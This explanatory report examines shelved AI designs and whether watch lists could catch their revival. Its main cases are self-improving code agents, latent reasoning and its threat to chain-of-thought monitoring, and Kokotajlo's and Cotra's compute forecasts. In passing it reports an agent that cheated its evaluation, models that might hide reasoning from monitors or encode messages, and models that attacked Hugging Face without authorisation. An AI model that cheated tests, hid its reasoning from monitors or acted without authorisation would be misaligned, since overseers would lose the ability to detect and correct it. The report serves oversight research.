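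A safe program can also become unsafe when conditions change. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with correct programs that checked permissions before acting, and had language models make them more efficient. A typical shortcut was to remember an earlier permission instead of checking again. The researchers then introduced a new way of revoking permission, which made some of these shortcuts unsafe. In 22 of 48 trials using parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system, selection by old test scores kept an unsafe program even though the archive contained a correct one.

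Retesting the archived programs under the new rules fixed all 22 cases on the original tests, though three of the 48 programs still failed on independent tests. Rejecting bad changes was not always enough, because when the current program and all the proposed replacements failed, a common rule left the current one running. Returning to the original program restored safety in every such case. With full testing and a safe fallback, the final programs were correct and still cost over 43% less to run, not counting the cost of the tests. These were small, artificial tasks with precise rules about permission, and a requirement such as honesty would be much harder to retest.

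### Did compute catch up?

The original Gödel machine is still dormant because nobody has met its requirement for proofs. But language models can now suggest sensible changes to code. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, explains that earlier self-improving systems had to search through vast numbers of low-level instructions or network weights. Language models greatly narrow that search.

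Compute mattered indirectly, since training those models took a great deal of it. But once companies sold access to them, a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost less than half the $46,000 that the individual in the earlier table could spend. Someone who tracked only how much compute a proof search needed would have had no warning. Gödel Agent, an earlier program inspired by Schmidhuber's design, was a better sign because it used a language model to modify itself.

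The developers also dropped the design's most demanding condition, the need for proof. That requirement had kept the design from running at all, and would have limited what it could do if it had run. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes the same trade across the field, with practical systems giving up the original guarantees for statistical approximations. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers replaced some of the lost protection with sandboxes and human review, but these work only if people keep using them.

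It is debatable whether this counts as a revival. The two systems have little in common beyond the general idea of a program that rewrites itself:

| | Gödel machine | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Source of changes | Systematic search | Language models |
| Condition for keeping a change | Proof of higher utility | Still able to edit code; scores guide later choices |
| Parts it can rewrite | All its software | The agent's code, but not the model or the selection rules |
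| Guarantee | No better alternative in waiting | None |

Schmidhuber's work from the 1990s is arguably a closer ancestor of the Darwin Gödel Machine, because both judge changes by measurement rather than proof. He and his colleagues built learners that changed their own learning strategies, measured the reward that followed, and undid changes that had not led to faster gains. His 2003 paper presents the Gödel machine as theoretically much more powerful than this method because it replaces measurement with proof.

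The objection is right about the mechanism, but Zhang and colleagues explicitly set out to make Schmidhuber's idea practical by relaxing its requirement for proof. Someone who had listed the Gödel machine as "waiting for faster proof search" would still have been right in 2025, but would have missed the arrival of programs that rewrite themselves. To anticipate those programs, they would also have had to ask what someone could build without the proofs.

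## AI models that reason without readable text

People caught the cheating agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine because it left readable changes in its code. Developers oversee language models in a similar way, by reading the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out in words before it answers. Researchers have built several designs that replace some or all of this text with latent reasoning, which takes place in the model's internal numbers. At least one of these designs dates from 2018. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that, as of November 2026, no company had confirmed using latent reasoning in a frontier model.

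Chain-of-thought monitorability is how well someone can tell what a model is doing, especially whether it is about to cause harm, by reading its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that reading the chain of thought can work far better than watching only a model's actions and answers. A switch to latent reasoning could therefore weaken oversight.

### Why a Transformer has to write things down

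A Transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer works on the results of the layer below. Attention also lets a layer use results from earlier tokens, but only from lower in the stack. Information can therefore move up the stack or forward in the text, but it can get back down only through the single token that the model picks at the top, which enters at the bottom on the next pass.

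When a calculation needs more successive steps than one pass allows, the model therefore has to write intermediate results as tokens. If each layer could do one step, a 60-layer model would have to write down at least four intermediate results to complete 300 steps. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this text to the working a person jots down for a hard maths problem. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), researchers from competing AI companies, universities and nonprofits, argued on the same grounds that models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks.

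However, a model that has to write may still write something misleading. Davies and Bearman describe models whose text justifies an answer they had already reached, or helps the calculation without describing it. In principle, a model could also hide a code in its choice of words. The evidence so far is fairly reassuring for hard tasks. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) cites experiments in which models that needed a chain of thought to do well struggled to hide their behaviour from a monitor.

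### Continuous thoughts, loops and diffusion

A continuous-thought model feeds the list of numbers from the top of its stack of layers straight back in at the bottom, without picking a token. It repeats this as many times as needed before it starts to write the answer. The list can carry much more information than a token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 152,000 passes on at most about 17 bits, whereas a list of 2,048 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold nearly 33,000.

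A recurrent-depth model, or looped Transformer, runs the same layers several times before producing each token. Running 20 layers eight times gives as many successive steps as running 160 layers once, with an eighth of the parameters. The model still writes a chain of thought, but it can do more computation between one token and the next. The Universal Transformer of 2018 already worked this way.

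A text-diffusion model starts with a block of random tokens, often called a canvas, and repeatedly revises the whole block until it becomes an answer. Some also pass lists of numbers, which people can't read directly, from one revision to the next.

The older LSTM also carried an unreadable memory from token to token. Developers replaced LSTMs with Transformers for better performance, but they also got models that had to write out long reasoning.

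### Counting the hidden steps

In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a measure of hidden reasoning called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest calculation a model can do without passing through anything a person can read. To measure it, they break the network into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and count the steps along the longest path. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. This method is more precise than counting layers, because one layer can involve many more successive steps than another.

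For each readable point u in the calculation, let C be any circuit of simple operations that computes u from the readable points before it. Then

opaque serial depth = max over u of [ min over C of (longest path in C) ]

The minimum covers only circuits of reasonable size, which rules out a gigantic table that lists every answer. Finding the shortest circuit is usually impractical, but any circuit that produces the same answers gives an upper bound, so the researchers use the network as its developers built it.

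Their example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies its response function, which takes 2 steps.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four inputs by their weights (1 step), adds the results in pairs (2 steps) and applies its response function (1 step), which takes 4 steps.
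- The output neuron multiplies and adds in the same way but has no response function, so it takes 3 steps.

The total is 9. Adding n numbers in pairs takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, so widening the network adds little depth. With 1,000 neurons in each hidden layer, the bound would rise only to 25.

The same method gives the following bounds for Google's Gemma models. The Gemma 3 figures come from hand calculations. The Gemma 4 figures come from an automatic calculator, whose results for Gemma 3 were about 28% higher than the hand calculations.

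| Model | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13,750 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 |

Text length has little effect on the bound for an ordinary Transformer. For Gemma 3 27B, the bound is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds only 20 steps. Text length affects other designs very differently. In the next table, L is the number of layers, D is the number of values that represent each token, and K is the number of continuous thoughts.

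| Design | The bound grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Transformer with a readable chain of thought | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, such as an LSTM | (L + T) × log D |
| Transformer with unreadable continuous thoughts | K × L × (log T + log D) |
| Model with an unreadable memory that lasts between conversations | No limit |

If Gemma 3 27B had 1,000 continuous thoughts before answering, its bound would rise from about 12,000 steps to about 12 million.

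Small differences in the bound mean much less. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than ordinary ones, because the calculator gave only 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model they had built. But the bound for Gemma 4 26B A4B, also a mixture-of-experts model, is about 1.5 times that of the ordinary 31B model. The calculator works from a model's code, so the gap may partly reflect how programmers wrote the code.

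The measure also describes how much hidden reasoning a design allows, not how much a trained model does. Using it requires a judgment about what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can use the information at that point to answer questions about the model's reasoning, and whether training pushed that information to resemble human writing.

### What has held these designs back

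Opaque serial depth also helps explain why continuous thought has been unattractive to developers. A calculation with a depth of 12 million takes at least 12 million steps in sequence, however many processors work on it. An ordinary Transformer can process a whole training text at once, but a model's continuous thoughts aren't available in advance, so the chips have to calculate them in order, as they do with an LSTM's memory. This is less of a problem for looped Transformers, because every token in a text can go through each loop at the same time.

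Language is also hard to improve on as a medium for reasoning. A model trained on trillions of words can already use language to record intermediate results. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) calls it a strong local optimum, meaning that small changes to how the model reasons would make it worse, so training would need strong pressure to reach a better alternative.

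Small models still do somewhat worse with continuous thoughts than with written reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared versions of a one-billion-parameter model on school maths problems. The version that wrote out its steps got 61.9% right, two that used continuous thoughts got about 56%, and one that answered immediately got 25.5%. Continuous thoughts gave most of the benefit of written reasoning in fewer steps, but both versions that used them had learned to do so by imitating written reasoning.

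More loops do not always help either. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) describes looped models that reach a correct result and then overwrite it in later loops. It proposes adding a component that learns which earlier results to keep and how much of each update to accept. With this component, a model of only 7 million parameters solved 97.9% of a set of very hard sudokus and kept improving past 20,000 steps. The result gives little reason to expect the same from a large language model, but it removes one reason to think that long loops can't work.

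The training problem may ease too. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a design that processes the known text in parallel and keeps only a smaller core sequential, though Zhang writes that its gains in reasoning and its efficiency on real hardware remain to be established. Developers also increasingly train models by rewarding correct answers. Models already have to generate those answers one token at a time, so a sequential design would slow this kind of training less. Cheaper computing power would reduce the cost of sequential training but not the delay, so a feasibility date based on FLOP would be misleading for continuous thought. A better sign would be a latent model that performed as well as a model that reasons in writing, given the same training time.

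### A diffusion model that was mostly readable

The best test of a large model with unreadable intermediate states is the June 2026 study of DiffusionGemma by Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which also developed the model. DiffusionGemma is a text-diffusion version of Gemma 4 26B A4B. Between revisions of its text, it passes on a token for each position, along with a list of numbers that blends the likely tokens for that position.

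DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is at most 608,016 if nobody can read these blends, which is 28.6 times the ordinary model's depth. The bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times the ordinary model's depth, if people can read them. The larger figure assumes the maximum of 48 revisions, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16.

To find out which figure was more realistic, the researchers limited each blend to the tokens that the model gave a probability above 3%. The model's scores on coding, maths and science tests did not fall, so it evidently did not need the rest. The researchers then examined the tokens that were kept in answers to 800 user prompts. Even in the earliest revisions, more than 85% matched or resembled words that ended up at the same position or within ten positions of it, so the blends were mostly guesses at the answer rather than a private language.

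A monitor that read the finished responses did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4. However, DiffusionGemma writes long responses in blocks called canvases, and it reads each finished canvas as ordinary text before starting the next. The test therefore covered a mixture of diffusion and normal written reasoning.

Engels and colleagues also found reasoning that did not appear in the final text. They asked the model to continue a number sequence but to write "Gold" in place of any number ending in 3. In some runs, it first wrote the number ending in 3, used it to work out the later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". The original number was visible only in the intermediate revisions. In another case, the model gave 9 as the number of squares between 400 and 800, wrote its explanation, and then changed the answer to 8.

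These results are encouraging, but they depend on how Google built DiffusionGemma. Its blends are made of word representations, which keeps them close to language. A continuous-thought model may not have this constraint. The researchers warn that heavy training on correct answers alone could make the blends much harder to read.

### Monitoring latent reasoning directly

In August 2026, Ferreira and colleagues published a test of whether other kinds of monitoring could make up for the loss of readable text. They compared the model that wrote out its steps with the two continuous-thought versions, CODI and SIM-CoT. They asked each question twice, once with a hint in which the user suggested the correct answer. If the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one, they counted the model as relying on it. The original maths models rarely relied on the hints, so the researchers trained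 all of them further to use hints.

The monitor had to detect this reliance from the hinted version alone. One kind of monitor read the model's written reasoning. Another read text recovered from the continuous thoughts by finding the words closest to them. A third, a small program called a probe, examined the model's internal numbers as it answered. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table also gives scores for monitors tested on a dataset they had not been trained on. The scores for the original datasets are calculated from the changes the paper reports.

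| What the monitor examined | Maths | New maths | Common sense | New common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Text recovered from CODI | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Internal numbers, written-reasoning model | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Internal numbers, CODI | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Internal numbers, SIM-CoT | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

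In maths, written reasoning was useful for detecting when a model that wrote out its reasoning had relied on a hint, because its answer then conflicted with its last calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. Written reasoning was much less useful for common-sense questions, where a model can make up plausible support for almost any answer.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the type of task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the reasoning was latent. Their experiment supports this conclusion but gives little evidence about long hidden plans. The same probe scored 0.91 in maths and 0.94 on common sense with a model that did no reasoning, so it was probably detecting a trace of the hint in the answer. The probe also needed thousands of labelled examples of the behaviour, which developers won't have for a kind of misconduct they have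 never seen. A general-purpose language model with no such training scored 0.88 by reading the written maths reasoning. SIM-CoT's probe did little better than guessing on new common-sense questions.

### The argument over GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) presented this as fact, while *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) treated it as a rumour. Two months later, Davies and Bearman wrote that OpenAI had still not categorically confirmed it.

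Some safety researchers were alarmed. Hashim reports that Ryan Greenblatt said the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Several experts told Kahn that they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. Recurrent depth can reduce the computing power each prompt needs, so competitors would have a reason to copy it and add more loops, until the written reasoning no longer mattered.

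Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had worked to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring, and his colleagues said it had limited the use of loops. He also said that frontier models including Astra were within a factor of two of GPT-4's computational depth, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation of Raschka's article. A factor of two is a small difference in opaque serial depth. Gemma 3 27B is 2.6 times as deep as the smallest Gemma 3, and a thousand continuous thoughts would multiply the depth by a thousand. Outsiders can't check Pachocki's claim without knowing the models' designs.

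Raschka argues that loops did not shorten Astra's reasoning. He thinks stronger models write less because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. This is plausible, but a chain of thought can get shorter without becoming less informative. OpenAI itself reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in Astra, and a much larger range of tasks that it can do without writing out its reasoning.

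Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which he co-wrote, mostly supports him. It found that models reason better without written steps as their perplexity, another way to express pretraining loss, falls. But some architectural changes also improved this ability, so design still matters. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Oversight of ordinary Transformers could therefore decline gradually, and someone watching only for a revival of latent designs would miss it.

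In the near term, developers seem more likely to gradually mix written and latent reasoning than to switch completely, because written reasoning still works well and long chains of latent reasoning are slow to train. But they have an incentive to switch, since putting reasoning into words discards most of the information in a model's internal state.

It is harder to say how much oversight a switch would remove. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without authorisation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened. OpenAI has said that its monitoring system would probably have caught the activity if the system had been running. Probes and recovered text might replace some of this oversight, but nobody has shown that they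 would work in such a case.

### Telling outsiders about the design

Davies and Bearman, in a project for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose that developers report five things about each frontier model:

- whether it still needs a chain of thought for complex reasoning, which qualified outsiders would check using the raw text and relevant details of the architecture
- how easily a person can follow the text, on a scale from 0 to 4
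- how well the text matches the model's actual reasoning, according to several kinds of test
- what share of harmful behaviour the monitoring system misses
- how much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than with the model's actions alone

The architecture details would go to governments, accredited researchers and independent evaluators, not to the public. Companies have good reasons for secrecy, since competitors could copy the design and raw reasoning sometimes contains dangerous information. There is some precedent for limited access, as developers have shared raw chains of thought with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic has said it would generally seek to share architectural information that is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warned that such information could easily leak.

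OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each reported some of the five indicators by mid-October 2026, but none had reported all five. Each indicator had appeared in at least one company's reports, so reporting all five looks achievable. However, the companies used different tests, and outsiders could rarely repeat them.

Davies and Bearman cite an earlier report by Delaney and others, *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, on the competitive pressure to drop written reasoning and on disclosure as one way to resist it. Dropping written reasoning could make models cheaper and more capable, so a company may hesitate to keep reasoning readable unless it knows its rivals are doing the same. Shared reporting could give it that assurance and would also make a decline in readability embarrassing. Embarrassment doesn't always prevent a release, though. OpenAI disclosed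 Astra's decline, attracted heavy criticism and released the model anyway. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) makes the narrower proposal that every frontier laboratory publish how its models' ability to work without written reasoning changes with perplexity, as OpenAI has done. These results would reveal the gradual decline, and a model that did much better without written reasoning than its perplexity predicted might have an unusual design.

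The architecture details would give the earliest warning of a revived latent design. A law based on training compute would miss the change, because a looped model can use the same number of FLOP as an ordinary one. The automatic depth calculator by Brown-Cohen and colleagues needs only the model's code and runs in seconds, so an evaluator could check a design before the company spent anything on training it. If the company was worried about leaks, the evaluator could publish the depth and keep the design secret. The estimate would be too rough to reliably show a twofold difference, but it would easily show a change from thousands of hidden steps to millions.

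## A 2021 list of designs that needed more compute, and how a watch list could work

An evaluator can check a shelved design only if somebody remembers it, so keeping a list would help. One short list is already public. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) asked what people could build with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times more compute. (An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten.) Some of the largest training runs of the time had used about 10^23 FLOP, so the hypothetical runs use 10^35.

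Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the post as part of a forecasting project for the Center on Long-Term Risk, not to keep watch on dangerous designs. He wanted to know how likely this much compute was to produce transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He put the chance at 90% and later lowered it to 80%.

### Five ways to spend 10^35 FLOP

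OmegaStar is a giant version of AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that played the video game StarCraft. AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP to train and had about a tenth as many parameters as a honeybee has connections between its neurons. OmegaStar would be ten million times larger, about the size of a human brain by that measure. It would train on all 30,000 games in the Steam online store, playing each for as long as AlphaStar played StarCraft, which would take about 10^34 FLOP. Some of the remaining compute would go to training it to predict missing words, missing parts of images and what comes next in videos, and to having it chat with billions of people.

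Amp(GPT-7) begins with a language model of 10^17 parameters, over half a million times as many as GPT-3, trained on the world's text, audio and video using 10^34 FLOP. The public then writes a library of functions, which are prompts that make the model do one job, such as checking a fact. The model learns to use these functions and to write new ones. Some functions divide a task among others, forming what the post calls a bureaucracy. The last step creates 50,000 different bureaucracies, runs each for 100 million function calls, copies and varies the best, and repeats this for 50,000 generations. That comes to about 10^35 FLOP, but a commenter noticed that this figure allows only one token per call, which is far too few.

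Crystal Nights, named after a short story, would repeat evolution. Simple creatures with many kinds of bodies and minds would compete in a planet-sized virtual world, for a billion simulated years if necessary. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) had estimated that repeating evolution would take about 10^41 FLOP, so Crystal Nights would have to be a million times more efficient than evolution was.

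Skunkworks applies the same principle to engineering. NASA had already flown antennas designed by a program that varied a design, simulated the variants and kept the best. In tests on a model of the spacecraft, a pair of these antennas was 93% efficient, compared with 38% for a conventional pair. Skunkworks would run simulations with a million times more compute and try 1,000 variations of each design for 1,000 generations. Kokotajlo suggested it might help design nanomachines, or make it easier for small states and other groups to build weapons of mass destruction.

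Neuromorph starts with a scan of a human brain. Researchers would build a simulation that matches the scan as closely as possible and fill the gaps with random but biologically plausible details. At 1.2 million FLOP per second for each neuron, a whole brain needs about 10^17 FLOP per second, and a simulated year needs about 10^25 FLOP after rounding up. The first brain would probably produce gibberish, so the project would try 100,000 brains in each of 100,000 generations.

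### Inputs without outcomes

A reviewer of the post objected that it describes how to use up compute and leaves readers to assume the result would be powerful. The post's case for Skunkworks, for example, is little more than that extra compute would help with engineering simulations. The reviewer also pointed out that GPT-3's training budget would have been enough for a small version of the Amp search, with about 1,600 bureaucracies and 1,600 generations. If that was too small to be worth trying, the post should have explained what 50,000 of each would achieve.

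The objection is right, and it matters even more for a watch list, because a reviewer who doesn't know what a design would do can't decide how much to worry about it. xAI's model Grok 4 illustrates the problem. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, xAI had pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any other model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

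Kokotajlo agreed that he could have argued for the outcomes, and said he had mainly lacked space and time. He was also already uneasy about sketching designs for powerful AI on the internet, and arguing forcefully that they would work would have made him more uneasy. He thought a million times more compute would have made much the same point, but chose a trillion to put "an extra smidgen of distance" between the post and ideas that someone could soon use.

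Another commenter doubted that Neuromorph lacked only compute. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons. A search through 100 generations of 100 simulated worms, each living for a day, would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP and cost about $3, yet the commenter knew of no convincing simulated worm. Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes could specify each of the 302 neurons separately, which is impossible for the billions in a human brain. Neither had studied the worm research closely enough to settle the question.

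### Cotra's compute requirements

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had started from the outcome and asked how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. She estimated this in six ways, all with some basis in biology. For the estimate based on evolution, she multiplied the time since the first neurons, about 10^16 seconds, by the computation in all animals' nervous systems at any moment, about 10^25 FLOP per second. For the one based on a human lifetime, she multiplied 10^15 FLOP per second by a billion seconds to get 10^24 FLOP, then multiplied that by 1,000 because AI learns less efficiently than children do.

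Three of the estimates are based on a neural network that does about ten times as much computation per second as the brain. They differ in how long the network must act before it gets one useful piece of feedback. Writing a sensible sentence gives feedback within seconds, while learning to run a project might take months. A network with more parameters needs more pieces of feedback, so long waits greatly increase the computation needed to train it.

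| Basis of the estimate | Median requirement (FLOP) | Probability that it is about right |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, feedback after about 30 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Information in the human genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

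The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution estimate is too low. The overall median is about 10^35, so Cotra in effect answered 50% to the question that Kokotajlo answered 90%.

Two features of her method are worth copying. She assigned probabilities to a range of compute requirements, and she looked for cheap tests that should already have succeeded if an estimate were right. The genome estimate, for instance, implied that for around $2 million someone could have trained a model to learn new video games about as well as a person. Nobody had, despite various attempts, so she lowered that estimate's probability. She also lowered the probability of very low requirements, because companies could already have afforded them. This last argument is risky for shelved designs, which people may have ignored for other reasons.

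Six years later, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* checked the forecast. Cotra had predicted the growth in spending fairly well, but had assumed that better methods would add only about 30% a year to what a given amount of compute could do, when the observed figure was about 200%. With spending, chips and methods combined, she had expected progress of 3.6× a year, and it was 10.7×. A trillion-fold gap closes in about 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at the actual rate. This correction applies to methods that thousands of people are improving, so it would be wrong to use it for Neuromorph.

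### The list in December 2026

Nobody has come close to 10^35 FLOP. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in July 2026 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26. GPT-6 Astra used nearly 10^27, about a hundred-millionth of Kokotajlo's budget.

Even so, developers have built much of Amp(GPT-7) on a small scale. Language models now call tools, write their own programs and hand parts of a task to other models. The Darwin Gödel Machine evolved better coding agents, though it ran for 80 rounds rather than 50,000 generations. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI estimates took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

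Only parts of OmegaStar have advanced. Large models learn from text, images and video and talk to huge numbers of people, as the post imagined. But when Epoch AI searched in 2025 for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, only 100 times the compute AlphaStar used, it found no public ones for playing games. It also found none in biology, one of the fields where Skunkworks might be useful. Automated searches for better designs exist, including the one that shrank Google's quantum attack circuits, but chips have improved far too little since 2020 to make it affordable to run simulations a million times more detailed.

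Crystal Nights and the full version of Neuromorph remain untried because nobody has enough compute. Simulating one brain for a year would now take about a hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra, but a detailed brain model might also need about 100 petabytes of memory.

A government that had listed the five designs in 2021 and planned to review them when 10^35 FLOP became affordable would still be waiting, and would have missed the arrival of AI agents. This test is slightly unfair, because Kokotajlo chose a budget that he thought would be more than enough. But his smaller alternative, a million-fold increase to 10^29 FLOP, would also have triggered the review too late. A list should therefore include the compute needed for the smallest useful version of each design, and somebody should look for such versions regularly.

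### What an entry could look like

Neuromorph is a convenient example because its compute requirement is easy to divide. The entry below adds a hypothetical pilot with 100 brains in each of 100 generations, which would take 10^29 FLOP. The dates come from the feasibility-date formula and the budgets in the earlier table: 10^28 FLOP for a state, 10^27 for a company and 10^21 for an individual. The dates assume that nobody improves the method.

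The growth rate is harder to choose. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. But according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only about 2.5× a year, and one company's compute can't grow faster than the total supply forever. For states and companies, the earlier date in each range assumes growth of 4× a year, and the later date assumes 2.5×.

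| Field | Entry for Neuromorph |
|---|---|
| Compute requirement | 10^25 FLOP for one brain-year, 10^29 for the pilot, 10^35 for the full search; performance unknown |
| Other missing inputs | Sufficiently detailed brain scans; rules for how simulated neurons learn; enough fast memory |
| Feasibility date, pilot | State 2028–2029; company 2030–2031; individual about 2073 |
| Feasibility date, full search | State 2038–2044; company 2040–2047; individual after 2100 |
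| Review trigger | A simulated worm that keeps what the real worm had learned; a much better brain scan; any published pilot; the earliest date above |
| Likely harm | A capable agent whose reasoning nobody can read or correct; possible suffering in the simulated brains |
| Last review | December 2026 |

The company's dates may be about a year too late. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected one Microsoft site to be able to do more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. In three months, the site would provide about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, over three times the figure assumed in the entry for that date.

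An error of a year hardly matters, because the scans and learning rules are probably further away than the compute. Successfully simulating a worm is a better trigger than any date. Researchers could train two groups of worms to respond to a signal in opposite ways, scan them, and see whether the simulations respond differently too. If they do, that would show that a scan can capture what an animal has learned. But if Kokotajlo is right that worms are unusually hard to simulate, someone could simulate a larger brain first, so the entry needs more than one trigger.

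### Sleeping beauties

Choosing entries would be easier if neglected papers showed some sign that they were about to become important. Researchers who study citations call a paper a sleeping beauty if it goes almost unnoticed for years and then suddenly attracts many citations. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) scored 22 million papers on this pattern, using a measure called the beauty coefficient.

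Let c_t be the number of citations a paper receives t years after publication, and let t_m be the year in which it receives the most. Draw a straight line from the first year's citations, c_0, to the peak. The beauty coefficient adds up how far the paper falls below that line each year:

B = sum from t = 0 to t_m of [ c_0 + (c_{t_m} − c_0) × t/t_m − c_t ] / max(1, c_t)

Dividing by c_t gives less weight to years when the paper already had several citations. Suppose a paper has no citations until year 10, when it gets 20. The line rises by two a year, so the shortfalls are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18, and B is 90. If the 20 citations had come in year 20, B would be 190.

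The highest score, 11,600, belongs to a 1906 chemistry paper that was rarely cited until 2002. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis, a standard way to simplify data, was also rarely cited until 2002.

The coefficient identifies these papers only afterwards because it depends on the peak. In year 9 the paper in the example had no citations, so its score was zero, the same as for a paper that nobody will ever read. The score can be ambiguous even after a paper awakens. *Forsaking your own* describes a 1980 paper by Eugene Garfield, itself about delayed recognition, that received 19 citations in both 2018 and 2023. It therefore has two beauty coefficients, depending on which peak one uses. (The study is *Forsaking your own* (2025).)

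Chance accounts for some revivals, but probably not the extreme ones. *A mathematical theory of citing* simulates scientists who choose their references largely at random, and some of the simulated papers become sleeping beauties. But when Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citations between physics papers, no paper scored above 30, while one of the real papers scored 1,722.

Some of the findings could still help someone keeping a watch list. For about 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other fields. A list maintained only by AI researchers might miss a new use that a neuroscientist or chip designer finds for an old method. Patents may give earlier warning. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (van Raan and Winnink, 2019) found that patents cite a growing share of sleeping beauties before other scientists notice them. Judging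 how useful this signal is would also require counting the patents that cite papers nobody ever revives.

### False alarms and track records

Most neglected papers stay neglected. Van Raan and Winnink studied medical papers that averaged no more than one citation a year in their first five years. Only 5,247 of them, roughly one in a thousand, averaged at least five a year over the next five years, while about 4.28 million did not. Papers neglected for twice as long were about a tenth as likely to become well cited later.

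Even a good test would produce mostly false alarms at that rate. Suppose it catches 90% of the papers that will awaken and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Among a million papers, it would flag 900 correctly and about 50,000 wrongly, so only one warning in 56 would be right. Experts who picked promising designs by hand would start from better odds, but nobody knows how much better. An awakened paper also may not be dangerous. False alarms would be tolerable if each led only to an hour of reading, but very harmful if each led to a ban.

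Governments and companies already do horizon scanning, which means searching systematically for early signs of important changes. A programme can measure how well it works only if it records its expectations in advance, with dates, and later counts the misses and false alarms as well as the successes. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is a suitably precise question about whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. Many such questions would produce a track record, and a sudden change in the forecasts could trigger a review. But developers often keep their training compute secret, so even this question may be hard to settle, and it doesn't cover which design would use the compute.

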